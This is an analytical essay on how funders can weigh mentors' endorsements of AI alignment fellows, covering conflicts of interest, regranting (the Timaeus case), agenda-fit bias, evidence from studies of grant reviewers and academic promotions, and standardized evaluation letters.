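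The mentor can make finer distinctions when his conflict of interest is smaller. If he wants only 5 extra points for Marta, he can use three categories, with borders at about 13 and 47. If he wants 25 or more, the funder can't learn anything from what he says. Whenever there are several categories, the top one is the widest, so a biased mentor can be fairly precise about weak fellows but must be vague about good ones. The high support scores from summer 2023 fit this pattern, but they would look the same if mentors were generous and had nothing to gain.

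A real funder doesn't know how large the mentor's bias is, so she can't work out where his categories begin, but she can still learn from how he ranks his fellows. A mentor who equally wants each of his five fellows funded gains nothing by swapping the second and the fourth, so he can rank them honestly even when he inflates their scores. His ranking becomes less reliable if he needs one of the five to finish a paper.

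A mentor has a reason not to exaggerate if he expects the same funder to ask him about other fellows later, provided she finds out how this fellow did and remembers who recommended them. But she is more likely to notice when he overpraises a fellow than when he undersells one, because she sees the projects she funds fail but may never hear that a fellow she rejected did well elsewhere. Concern for his reputation therefore discourages too much praise more than too little.

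In work published in 2006, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied an adviser who cares only about seeming well informed. They found that even this adviser usually has a reason not to report exactly what he observed, and that he can credibly pass on only part of it. One reason is that a surprising opinion is more likely to look like a mistake. Marta's mentor might have a slight hunch that she will do better than a fellow with two conference papers. If he says so and the other fellow does better, he looks like a poor judge, so he may give the ranking the funder already expects. This would hurt fellows with short records most, because they depend most on what only the mentor has noticed.

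### When the mentor could have hired the fellow

Bruce Greenwald's 1986 model of the labor market starts from the fact that employers know their own workers better than outsiders do. Employers try harder to keep the good ones, so the people who change jobs are worse on average than those who stay, an effect economists call adverse selection. Other employers therefore offer job changers less, including those who left for reasons unrelated to ability.

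A mentor with a vacancy is in the same position as Greenwald's employer. In the earlier invented group of 100 fellows, 30 could lead independent research. If every mentor could hire, and together they hired 15 of the capable fellows and 5 of the others, only 15 of the remaining 80 would be capable, or 19%.

Strong praise would not make up for this. Mentors strongly endorsed 27 of the capable fellows and 42 of the others. If all 20 hires came from these 69, then 12 capable fellows and 37 others would still need a grant or a job. The funder should give each of them a 24% chance of being capable, which is below the 30% she started with and too low for the six-month grant. The mentor may mean all of his praise, but he had a more exact opinion of the fellow when he decided not to hire him.

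This reasoning fails if the mentor couldn't have hired the fellow. Many mentors are academics or independent researchers with no jobs to offer, and others face headcount limits. If a quarter of mentors had vacancies and the funder didn't know which ones, she should lower her starting estimate only from 30% to 28%. She should lower it further for fellows who leave a program run by an employer that hires many of its fellows, as Anthropic does. Even so, Anthropic may have turned down people it liked.

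It also fails if the fellow would have turned down an offer. She may be unable to move to the mentor's city or get a visa, or she may want to finish a doctorate. If she did turn down an offer, the funder should instead raise the estimated chance that she is capable. In the invented figures, 15 of the 20 people mentors hired were capable, so an offer suggests a 75% chance, whether or not she accepts it.

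A funder looking for independent researchers should be especially slow to mark down candidates for not joining their mentor's team. Some may have left because they wanted to work on their own questions instead of the mentor's, and those are the kind of people the funder is looking for.

An employer competing with the mentor has a different problem, because a mentor who hopes to keep a fellow might tell another lab that she "could use another year", or recommend a second fellow more warmly. A lukewarm reference from him is then weaker evidence against her than one from a mentor with no vacancy. In either case, it helps to ask whether he had a vacancy, whether he offered it to her, and what she said. Marta's mentor tells the funder that his team had no vacancy this year, so her estimate does not change.

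### Rewarding people for good referrals

Lori Beaman and Jeremy Magruder published an experiment in 2012 on whether rewards change whom people recommend. They recruited people in Kolkata for casual work doing laboratory tasks, then invited them to refer someone they knew for the same work. They randomly assigned some participants to receive a fixed fee for a referral and others to receive a payment that depended on how well the person they referred performed.

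Participants whose payment depended on their referral's performance referred fewer relatives and more coworkers. Those who had done well on the tasks themselves also brought in better performers than similar participants with a fixed fee, but those who had done badly did not, which suggests they couldn't tell who would be good at the work. Some people therefore knew which of their acquaintances were able, but with a fixed fee they had reason to do someone closer to them a favor.

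The work in Kolkata was short and easy to score, whereas a fellow's research may take years to judge. The participants could refer anyone they knew, while a mentor gives his opinion of the one or two fellows he had. He also knows them through work, so he probably favors them less than a participant would favor a cousin. But if the result still applies to mentors, a reward for accurate endorsements, which no alignment fellowship seems to offer, would help only with mentors who are already good judges.

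### Mentors who fund their former fellows

Regranting comes closer to such a reward. A donor gives a budget to an expert, called a regrantor, who decides alone which projects to fund. Manifund, a nonprofit grant platform, started a regranting program in 2023 with 14 unpaid regrantors, who received budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Manifund tries to give more money to regrantors whose earlier grants turned out well. A mentor who is also a regrantor can fund a former fellow instead of recommending her to someone else, and his later budget may depend partly on how she does.

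The best-known case is Timaeus, an alignment research group. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) describes how four regrantors gave its founders $143,200 in 2023. Evan Hubinger, who gave the most, had mentored one of the founders, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS. The team wanted six months to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. This approach looks for sudden changes during a model's training and studies the structures they leave inside it. The team wrote in its Manifund proposal that it had no other funding yet but had applied to two other funders.

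Richardson, who works for Manifund, calls the grant "the sweet spot for regranting". Donors could see from public information that Hubinger was an expert, but they needed his private knowledge to see that Hoogland's next project deserved money. Manifund (2025) even preferred Hubinger's grants to his own former fellows over his grant to MATS itself, because the fellows had less money and got less attention from other funders.

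There is a good argument for this view. Hubinger had seen Hoogland work, which a committee reading the proposal had not. By funding Timaeus, he also gave up the chance to fund someone else with that money. In a write-up of another grant on Manifund, he said that he would have paid the full amount but was running out of money. A mentor can email a recommendation for every fellow without using up any budget, but a grant from a limited budget shows whom the mentor preferred to the alternatives. It is still a weaker commitment than a job offer, because the money belongs to a donor and the mentor doesn't have to supervise the work it funds.

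Hubinger also had less to gain than many mentors would. The team credited one of its members, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, with first proposing the approach, so Hubinger was not paying for more work on his own project. Hoogland had left to start something new, as one hopes an independent researcher will.

Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* explains that two of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, added money because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement. Richardson nonetheless treats the four as separate opinions. He writes that he would have liked another large grant better if several regrantors had supported it, as they did with Timaeus, because that is further evidence from different experts. Kidd gave $20,000, two fifths of the $50,000 he had received to distribute, so he took the endorsement seriously. He also ran MATS, which benefits when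 its alumni succeed. His contribution is good evidence of how much he trusted Hubinger, but it adds much less to the evidence about Hoogland.

Manifund says that the reasons Hubinger and the other regrantors published helped when Timaeus later applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a larger donor. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that the early support played a significant role in getting later grants. Because these later grants partly resulted from Hubinger's judgment, they can't fully confirm it. By that winter, Hoogland and Murfet were MATS mentors alongside Hubinger.

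### Checking the success story

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) traces Timaeus's funding from 2023 onward. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 in autumn 2023, and Coefficient Giving gave it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calls this Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far.

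Manifund then estimates what the first grants would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a 53-fold return, which would turn the original $143,000 into $7.6 million. Manifund concludes that this one investment would more than pay back the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting.

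The conclusion depends heavily on the 20%, which is Manifund's guess. Manifund considers it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Below about 14%, though, the investment would no longer cover the $5.2 million. The calculation also leaves out dilution, which reduces early investors' share of a startup when it sells new shares. Manifund assumes that each year's donors buy the same share of the organization. If that share were 20%, fundraising in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have reduced the value of the early investors' stake by almost half, to about $3.9 million.

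Even a correct figure would measure only how much later funders gave, and those funders may have misjudged the research. Richardson thought Timaeus had shown its approach was worth pursuing, and pointed to its many papers, but said he was not well placed to judge the approach himself. He also thought the team would probably have found other money without the regrants. In that case, Hubinger's grant mainly let the team start several months earlier and with more security.

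The larger problem in judging mentors is that Manifund chose this example after it knew the outcome. In its appeal for donations, Manifund (2026) argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", and presents six, after asking an AI system to rank its past grants with hindsight. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects by mid-2026. The argument is reasonable for a donor who cares about the total return, since one enormous success can make up for many failures, but it doesn't establish that mentors are good at choosing among their former fellows.

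Luck could easily produce one such success. If mentors picked 20 former fellows at random from a group in which one in 20 would build something like Timaeus, they would have a 64% chance of picking at least one of those people. To test the mentors' judgment, someone would have to list every regrant from a mentor to a former fellow, including the unsuccessful ones, and compare the results with grants to similar people whom the regrantor had not trained. Manifund's public records make much of this possible, but nobody seems to have done it.

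### What the platform discloses

Manifund publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons for every grant. For his other grant, Hubinger also had to state his main reservations, how he chose the amount, and any conflicts of interest. Readers can therefore disagree with a specific person's decision, which they can't do when a mentor praises someone in a private call. Manifund checks grants before paying them and can veto any, but it defers strongly to regrantors.

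Its rules allow regrantors to fund their own projects, with more scrutiny. They don't mention projects by a regrantor's former fellows, which can be hard to separate from the regrantor's own. In 2026, for example, Neel Nanda gave $19,200 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", according to Manifund's *Neel Nanda*. The title suggests research from his own MATS stream. If so, he would have a more direct interest in the result than Hubinger had in Timaeus, though the grant may still be an excellent use of money and Nanda may be the person best able to judge it.

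Richardson discusses a clearer case, in which Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spent $250,000 of his regranting budget on a publication the center was starting. Richardson thought this a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, because a donor who admires the center's work could give to it directly. Regranting is for donors who trust an expert to find good work by other people. Hendrycks objected to the choice of example because the publication was only a couple of weeks old. By Richardson's test, a mentor who pays a former fellow to continue the mentor's own project is using the donor's money much as Hendrycks did, even if the fellow's name is on the application.

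A regrantor can reduce the conflict by paying only part of the cost. When someone asked for money to study the impact of AI safety organizations, Kidd disclosed that he helped run one and advised several others. He funded part of the project, both to limit his conflict of interest and to leave room for other donors. A mentor could do the same for a former fellow, but the other donors add an independent check only if they evaluate the proposal themselves. Weinberg and Kidd apparently did this only in part for Timaeus.

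Larger funders treat the relationship more cautiously. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, written before the funder became Coefficient Giving, asks staff who investigate grants to disclose "professional mentors/mentees" along with relatives, close friends and former employers. Depending on how serious the conflict is, the staff member may have to tell the people who approve the grant, let an independent reviewer evaluate it, or withdraw from the investigation. Under these rules, someone in Hubinger's position might have had no part in the decision about Timaeus. That would have made the decision more impartial, but the funder might have lost the opinion of the person who knew Hoogland's work best.

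The policy covers only the funder's own staff, so Marta's mentor doesn't have to submit a list of his relationships when one of them phones for his opinion. The caller will learn about an unfinished paper only if she asks or he brings it up.

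## Separating independent judgment from agreement with the mentor's agenda

A mentor can overrate a fellow because she shares his view of the field, even if he has no paper to finish or vacancy to fill. He may not notice, because he will see good judgment in a fellow who finds his questions important and his arguments convincing, and will think that one who keeps doubting his premises has missed the point.

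### How agenda fit gets into an endorsement

Mentors in a MATS stream choose fellows to suit their own projects, so agenda fit matters before any research starts. The funder needs to know whether Marta could start a different project. Her mentor may not be the best judge of that, even if he is, as Rocket and colleagues put it, "the best judge of contributors to their research projects".

Most mentors then shape or assign the project, so a mentor usually evaluates work that he wanted someone to do. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors how their fellows could have suited the program better, one answered that they could always be better at everything, but "at some point they wouldn't want to be my scholars anymore". Researchers with strong ideas of their own may never apply to a stream like that, which would leave its mentor with few such researchers to compare Marta with.

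Sharing a mentor's research interests can raise a fellow's rating in two ways. Suppose a fellow, Marta, cares about AI control, so she works hard on a control project and does it well. Her mentor also likes that she shares his worries, so he gives her the benefit of the doubt when a result is unclear. If she stays on the project, her enthusiasm will keep producing good work, and only his generosity makes the rating too high. If she moves to a project on the mathematics of agents, which bores her, the rating will be too high for both reasons.

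### What the praise has to mean

"She's excellent" can mean that Marta is good at her mentor's project, good at research, or good at choosing research. To be good at the project, she needs the right programming skills and enough interest in AI control to keep going. If she is good at research, she would also get sound results on an unfamiliar problem someone else picked. If she is good at choosing research, she can find a problem worth six months of work and tell when to give it up. People who have one of these abilities often have the others, but her mentor has only seen her work on one project, which he chose for her.

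| Decision | What the fellow has to be good at | Does fit with the mentor's agenda help? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension on the same project | The mentor's project | Yes |
| Job on the mentor's team | The mentor's project and research in general | Yes |
| Job on a team with another agenda | Research in general | Only if the two agendas share premises |
| Grant to continue the mentor's line of work alone | Research in general, and choosing the next step | Partly |
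| Grant for the fellow's own idea | Choosing research | Very little |

An endorsement is far more useful if the mentor says which of these he means. "She would do well on any control project that someone else had scoped" is high praise to an employer who has such projects. A funder can also act on it by offering the grant only if Marta finds someone to advise her on direction.

### The case for asking someone who shares the agenda

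A mentor committed to an agenda usually understands the work better than anyone else the funder could call. He knows which results are hard to get and which obvious experiments have already failed, so he can tell a clever fix from a routine one. A researcher from another part of the field might not see why removing a formatting quirk from a test set was worth an afternoon's work.

Newcomers also have good reason to defer. In her third week, Marta has spent far less time thinking about control than her mentor has, so if they disagree about what to work on, he is more likely to be right. A fellow who insists on her own direction at that stage may be bad at recognizing when someone knows more than she does.

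If the mentor's premises are correct, agreeing with them is a sign of good judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exactly one of two views on a research question is right. Fellows with good judgment pick the right one 80% of the time, and the others pick at random. If the mentor's view has a 70% chance of being right, 62% of the fellows with good judgment will agree with him, compared with 50% of the rest. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.24, so a funder who hears that a fellow agrees should raise her estimate that the fellow has good judgment from 30% to about 35%. Her estimate should stay at 30% if the mentor's view is no more likely to be right than the other one. It should also stay there if he only admitted people who already agreed with him, because then every fellow in the stream agrees, whatever their judgment.

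### What alignment organizations have asked for

Many people in the field have wanted fellows who carry on existing work. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. Funders of independent researchers said they would prefer more proposals on a few promising directions, such as the agendas of MATS mentors, to "a profusion of speculative new agendas". A funder with that preference has a good reason to fund Marta if her mentor is confident that she will continue his program.

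Employers had similar preferences. Most small organizations were built around one founder's vision and had little use for a second person with a vision. Some managers at growing organizations were looking for people to manage research and had noticed that candidates with strong research vision and taste tended to be worse at compromise. They decided to hire for cooperation and leave the vision to the existing leaders. One interviewee, when asked whether their organization could use another "big ideas" researcher, said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people with ideas didn't have good ones.

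The arguments on the other side had become stronger by late 2025. The employers MATS interviewed at that time still mainly wanted people to run experiments on established agendas, but MATS argued that training someone who can set an agenda may be more valuable to the field than training another person to work on an existing one. A majority of the technical organizations expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the day-to-day experiments. If they are right, a mentor who praises a fellow for quickly carrying out the mentor's plans is praising a skill that will soon be less valuable. When a reader asked how well the predictions from 2024 had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

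MATS also has its own reason to want some disagreement. Rocket and colleagues describe its choice of mentors as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", some of which may fail. That variety protects the field if one mentor's agenda turns out to be useless. But if each mentor mostly endorses people who want to continue his own agenda, it does less to help a fellow with a good idea outside every mentor's agenda.

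How a funder should read a particular endorsement depends on what she wants to fund. If she wants more work on control, she can count agenda fit in Marta's favor, as long as she knows that the endorsement partly reflects it. But she would be misreading the endorsement if she took the mentor's enthusiasm about a shared agenda as a judgment of whether Marta can find a research direction herself.

### A rating that includes fit

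An invented formula shows how this could change a decision:

rating = ability + 0.5 × fit

Suppose a mentor's rating of a fellow equals the fellow's ability plus half of their fit with the mentor's agenda. Ability is scored on a ten-point scale, and fit runs from −2, for a fellow who rejects the agenda's premises, to +2, for one who shares them all. A fellow with an ability of 7 and a fit of +2 gets an 8, while a fellow with an ability of 8 and a fit of −1 gets a 7.5. The mentor has ranked the weaker researcher higher, although he reported his honest impression of both.

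The ranking depends on the weight of 0.5. With any weight below one third, the more able fellow would rank first. The true weight is unknown and surely differs between mentors. It may be close to zero for a mentor who enjoys an argument, and it could be negative for one who is hardest on the people whose work is closest to his own.

If the formula is roughly right, a mentor's ranking of his own fellows is more reliable than a comparison of fellows from different streams. He chose them all partly for fit, so their fit might vary only from +1 to +2, which can shift one fellow's rating relative to another's by at most half a point. A funder who compares Marta's 8 with an 8 from a mentor who accepts skeptics of his agenda could be wrong by much more.

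The formula also implies that a mentor holds applicants who disagree with his agenda to a higher standard of ability. Suppose he admits only applicants he would rate at 7.5 or higher. Someone who shares all his premises gets in with an ability of 6.5, but someone with a fit of −1 needs an 8. If skeptics and believers are equally able when they apply, the skeptics he admits will be the stronger researchers on average. This gives a funder a small reason to think well of a fellow who joined a stream without believing in its agenda, provided the mentor knew about her doubts when he chose her.

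### Reviewers judging work close to their own

Research on grant reviewers gives some idea of how knowledge and bias combine. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) matched almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with the committees that reviewed them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. This is fairly close to agenda fit, since researchers mostly cite work that is relevant to their own.

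Li compared applicants reviewed at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones. She held the total number fixed because well-known scientists get cited more. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised that applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

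Li needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones, to find out whether the reviewers were favoring their own area or recognizing good work. NIH applicants often propose research that is nearly finished and publish it whether or not they get the money, so she matched applications to papers that appeared soon after the review and used the papers' citations to measure the applications' quality. The related reviewers were biased toward applicants from their own area at every level of quality, but they were also better at telling which of those applicants were strong.

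Li explains this with a version of the cheap-talk model described earlier. An unbiased reviewer recommends an application if he expects it to be worth more than *U*, the value of the committee's next-best use of the money. A reviewer with a bias of *B* toward his own area recommends an application from that area if he expects it to be worth more than *U* − *B*. Suppose the next-best grant available to Marta's funder is worth 50, and a mentor has a bias of 10 toward his own agenda. He will recommend every fellow on that agenda whose grant he expects to be worth more than 40. The funder would do better with her next-best grant than with the fellows between 40 and 50, but she also finds those above 50, whom she could not have identified herself. If his bias were large enough, she would do better to ignore his recommendations.

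At the NIH, reviewers' information about applicants improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. In a draft of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li estimated that if committees had treated applicants related to influential members like everyone else, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%. In the final version, Li (2017) wrote that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

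That comparison leaves out how people react when they expect bias. Li told Jessica Love, a writer for Kellogg Insight, that a researcher who believes funders are biased against her field may put less effort into her research and her application. A fellow who expects bias would find it easier to work just as hard but change the opinions they express. If fellows think mentors reward agreement, some will express more agreement than they otherwise would, and their mentors will learn less about what they think.

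*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) uses individual reviewers' scores from 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of science. It measures how closely each proposal's text resembled the reviewer's earlier publications. Scores from reviewers whose publications were close to the proposal's topic strongly predicted the later publications and citations of funded projects, but scores from other reviewers did not. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on decisions, but their scores were no more predictive than those of other reviewers.

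The experts were generally accurate when their opinions were negative but made large errors when they were very positive. A preference for novel, riskier research did not seem to explain this difference. The foundation did not assign proposals at random, so the experts may have received ones that were easier to judge. Still, the pattern suggests that when a fellow works on a mentor's own agenda, a funder should give the mentor's doubts more weight than strong praise.

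In one experiment, closeness had the opposite effect. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at a US medical school, with 142 evaluators and 150 short proposals on endocrine diseases. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without seeing the applicants' names. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals near their own expertise, probably because they noticed more of the problems. The closest evaluators scored proposals 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant evaluators did.

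The two findings are easier to reconcile if closeness to a topic makes people critical, while knowing whose work it is, or wanting that kind of work to succeed, makes them generous. NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and could argue for them in a meeting, whereas the evaluators at the medical school had only an anonymous text. A mentor knows the topic well, but he also knows Marta, and any flaw he found in the design of her project would be partly his own.

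A funder can't avoid the problem just by sending Marta's proposal to anonymous experts. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field, by about the same amount, though they could not rule out that the novel proposals were worse on average. An anonymous panel might avoid the mentor's bias but mark a fellow down because her idea is unusual.

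### Evaluators who know the candidate

Unlike most grant reviewers, a mentor has worked with the person he is judging. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) studied how such ties affect decisions. From 2002 to 2006, candidates for professorships in Spain had to pass a national exam before a committee of seven, whose members the government chose by lottery. Few evaluators withdrew because of a conflict of interest. Of 832 professors chosen for committees that would judge their own former doctoral students, only 22 resigned.

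The lottery made it possible to compare candidates who were equally likely to know someone on the committee, some of whom did and some of whom didn't. About 11% of candidates passed. Having a thesis adviser or coauthor on the committee raised a candidate's chance of passing by 9 percentage points, or 78%. This was the same effect as being one standard deviation above average on publications, citations, doctoral students supervised and thesis committees combined. A colleague from the same university raised the chance by 35%, and a weaker tie, such as a professor who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee, raised it by 19%.

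Zinovyeva and Bagues then looked at the candidates' research over the next five years. Those who passed with an adviser, coauthor or colleague on the committee had weaker research records than other successful candidates, both before and after the exam. Those who passed with a weak tie to the committee did better afterwards than other successful candidates, most clearly in exams for associate professor. The published article, *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015), keeps this distinction and concludes that bias outweighed any gain in information when the evaluator was an adviser, colleague or coauthor.

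Cronyism is an obvious explanation for the close ties, but an adviser may also honestly believe his student works on the most important questions. The working paper quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter's remark that "we overrate the importance of our own types of research". The committee members may also have valued something that publications don't measure, such as helping colleagues, though the authors doubted this could explain such a large advantage.

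Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, reanalyzed the Spanish data along with similar data from Italy, without using later publications. Their method relies on favoritism lowering the bar for every connected candidate, whereas private information can be good or bad and so helps some connected candidates and hurts others. Private information therefore makes the committee's decisions look more random to an outsider who has only the candidates' records. They found signs of favoritism for associate and full professors in both countries, but signs of private information only for associate professors, whose abilities are less well known.

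Fellows are at an even earlier stage than candidates for associate professor, so a mentor should be able to tell evaluators more that isn't in their records. But the mentor has also supervised the fellow and often written a paper with her, and these were the ties with the most bias in the Spanish data. The weak ties that predicted better research were more like the fellow's connection to someone who had read her work carefully once and had no part in it.

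### What happens to people who leave their mentors' topics

Funders have some reason to separate agenda fit from promise. In a 2020 study of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi compared the protégés of scientists who later won a prize with the protégés of similar scientists who didn't. The future prizewinners' protégés were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves or reach other marks of great success. But the most successful protégés studied original topics rather than their mentors' topics, and wrote no more than a small fraction of their papers with their mentors.

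Jean Liénard and colleagues reported a related result in 2018 for 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields, who had trained under both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. These researchers were more likely to succeed in academia if their two mentors had different expertise and they combined the two kinds in their own work. So it may help a fellow to keep using what a mentor taught her while working on questions he would not have asked.

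Neither study shows that leaving a mentor's topic causes success. Scientists who are already doing well find it easier to get money for their own ideas, and people who pursued their own topics and failed may have left research before writing many papers. The results still count against treating a close match with the mentor's program as a sign of long-term promise.

### From careers to 12 weeks

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to fellowships. Members of the Spanish committees had a vote, while a mentor can only try to persuade a funder. Advisers had often known their doctoral students for years and might share a department with them for decades, so a mentor who has known a fellow for three months probably feels less loyalty. Most of the researchers also measured quality by publications and citations, which may favor people who work on popular agendas.

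It seems safer to assume that here, as in general, the people who know most about a piece of work also tend to favor it. A funder should therefore expect Marta's mentor to be both informative and somewhat biased. The funder can use his detailed observations and give less weight to his overall praise, especially when he is enthusiastic about the topic.

The findings on protégés describe whole careers, not what a fellow should do during the program. Marta spent her 12 weeks on her mentor's topic because that was the arrangement, so a funder would be wrong to mark her down for it. Some employers also think a period that short can't reveal independence. The findings become relevant once she can choose her own topic, when she applies for a grant or starts her next project.

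### Praise for work the evaluator disagrees with

Oliver Habryka's explanation of the Long-Term Future Fund's $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner is a good model for an endorsement that can't merely reflect agreement with the researcher's agenda. In Bergal and colleagues, Habryka says that he had not been excited by Turner's attempts to formalize when AI systems seek power, and was not very excited by shard theory either. He still thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years. The fund had made several by then, including three of about $30,000 each between 2020 and 2022.

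Turner's results surprised Habryka, who argued that it is more important to reward work that shows him he was at least partly wrong about a direction than work whose effects he is already sure of. He also said that Turner had presented the results on power-seeking in an overly academic and formal way, which led people to read too much into them.

A reader who knows that an evaluator disagrees with a researcher can correct the rating upward. Under the invented formula, an 8 for someone with a fit of −2 implies an ability of 9. The size of the correction is only as reliable as the formula, but its direction is clear, because agreement could not have inflated Habryka's rating. Something else could still have influenced him, such as the private conversations with Turner that he found interesting.

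Most mentors will find this harder to write than Habryka did, because he could draw on several years of Turner's published research and had not chosen Turner's topics. A mentor who proposed the project himself has to look for a smaller disagreement, perhaps over a method or an interpretation. He might write, "I thought this experiment was a waste of time and told her so. She ran it on a small sample, and the result changed our plan for the second half of the project." A reader who rejects his whole agenda could still learn something about her judgment from that.

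### Signs of independence

Of the signs of independent judgment, a mentor is most likely to have seen the fellow change a project's direction. The funder should ask what the team would have done without the fellow, who had the evidence first, and whether anyone had already suggested the change. Marta's afternoon with the formatting quirk is a strong example by these criteria, because the team was about to spend a month on larger experiments. But she changed how the team tested its monitor, not the question her mentor had set, so the example is better evidence of taste than of independent judgment.

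A disagreement is useful evidence of independent judgment if the mentor can explain the fellow's argument in terms she would accept. If he can, she probably made the argument clearly and he took it seriously. "She pushes back a lot" is much weaker evidence, because it is equally true of someone who is merely stubborn. It also helps to know how the disagreement ended. A fellow who drops her position after seeing a good counterexample has shown as much judgment as one who turns out to be right. A mentor who remembers only the arguments he lost, or only those he won, may be remembering selectively.

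If funders started to reward disagreement with mentors, fellows could learn to stage it. Objecting to a mentor's plan in a meeting is easy, but working out what evidence would settle the disagreement and then getting it is much harder. Funders should therefore give more weight to what a fellow did about a disagreement than to the disagreement itself.

Work done after the program, if there is any, is the best evidence of independent judgment, because the mentor no longer chooses the topic. Even a blog post, a small replication or the grant proposal itself can show whether the fellow has a reason for picking this question over a similar one, and whether she knows what result would make her stop. A fellow who has considered the alternatives and still agrees with her mentor that control is the most important problem is exercising independent judgment. Fellows in the extension phase are often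 still finishing their program project, so a lack of new work during those months means little.

One mentor's account of one disagreement is still limited evidence. Most of the people yams and colleagues interviewed thought the reliable way to recognize a researcher who can originate important ideas was long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. Only a few thought intelligence or programming tests would be enough.

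Marta's mentor has already told the funder that he never gave Marta the chance to propose a project. The funder now asks him about Marta's grant proposal, which is to look for kinds of sabotage that no small monitor could catch. He says he wouldn't spend six months on it, because he expects a small monitor with better training to catch nearly all of them. When he told Marta this in the last week of the program, she replied that the team had only tested sabotage that somebody already knew how to write, so its results couldn't settle the question. She also sent him a page describing an experiment that could. He still thinks she is wrong, but he would fund her. The funder can't attribute his endorsement to agreement with Marta's idea. But he specializes in control, and he may be right that the project will fail.

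## Getting a better endorsement or a second source of evidence

Marta's mentor would fund her even though he expects her project to fail. The funder can ask him for a more informative endorsement or look for evidence from someone else. Both take time, often from the experienced researchers who have the least to spare.

### A standard form for mentors

Some of the employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. The form might take a mentor an hour to fill in. Because all mentors would answer the same questions, they could no longer avoid mentioning a fellow's weaknesses by choosing their own topics, and employers could compare their answers.

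No alignment fellowship seems to have announced that its fellows leave with such a document. MATS does collect mentors' ratings under its four headings, and these show one way a form can fail, because mentors who thought well of a fellow's technical skill tended to think well of her motivation too. MATS's selection analysis, which is unsigned and hosted on a separate website from the program's, covers the ratings of 76 to 106 fellows in each of four cohorts. A single underlying factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation. If four ratings have an average correlation of *r*, the largest factor's share is about (1 + 3*r*) / 4, so the average correlation between headings was roughly 0.47 to 0.59.

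The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a general impression colors every separate judgment. Good fellows may also just be good at several things. Either way, an employer shouldn't count four high scores as four separate pieces of evidence. But the second-largest factor accounted for 21% to 23% of the variation, about twice the share expected if the ratings had only a general impression in common. Mentors do make some finer distinctions, and an employer learns more from a 9 and a 5 than from four 8s.

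A form can encourage such distinctions by requiring an example for each score and including an "I did not see this" box. Marta's mentor would have to tick that box for the item on choosing a research question.

### The standardized letter in emergency medicine

Emergency medicine in the United States has used a form like this for 30 years. Medical students who want to train in the specialty first work briefly in emergency departments, often one at their own school and one elsewhere. Doctors there evaluate them for the residency programs, which provide the specialist training. *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025) describes how a task force designed a standard letter in 1995 because free-form letters were long and hard to compare.

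Later versions made vague praise harder to give. In 2012 the task force renamed the "letter of recommendation" a "letter of evaluation", replaced adjectives with comparisons to other students, and limited the free text to 250 words. It also added a question about how much guidance the student would need as a resident, which is close to what Marta's funder wants to know. Some writers altered the form, so since 2016 all writers have completed it on a website that doesn't let them change the questions.

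Letter writers must also report how they ranked the previous year's students. *Emergency Medicine Clerkship Grading Scheme, Grade, and Rank-List Distribution* (Mannix, Beardsley and colleagues, 2024) collected these reports from letters written in the 2022–23 application cycle and compared them with data from 2016–17. *eSLOE 2.0* (Bord, Karl and Franzen, 2025) analyzed the first two cycles of a new version of the letter introduced in 2022.

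| Position on the program's rank list | Even use of the scale | 2016–17 | Reported in 2022–23 | New form, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10% | 18% | 17.6% | 20.5% |
| Rest of the top third | 23% | 37% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Middle third | 33% | 35% | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Bottom third | 33% | 10% | 11.8% | 10.0% |

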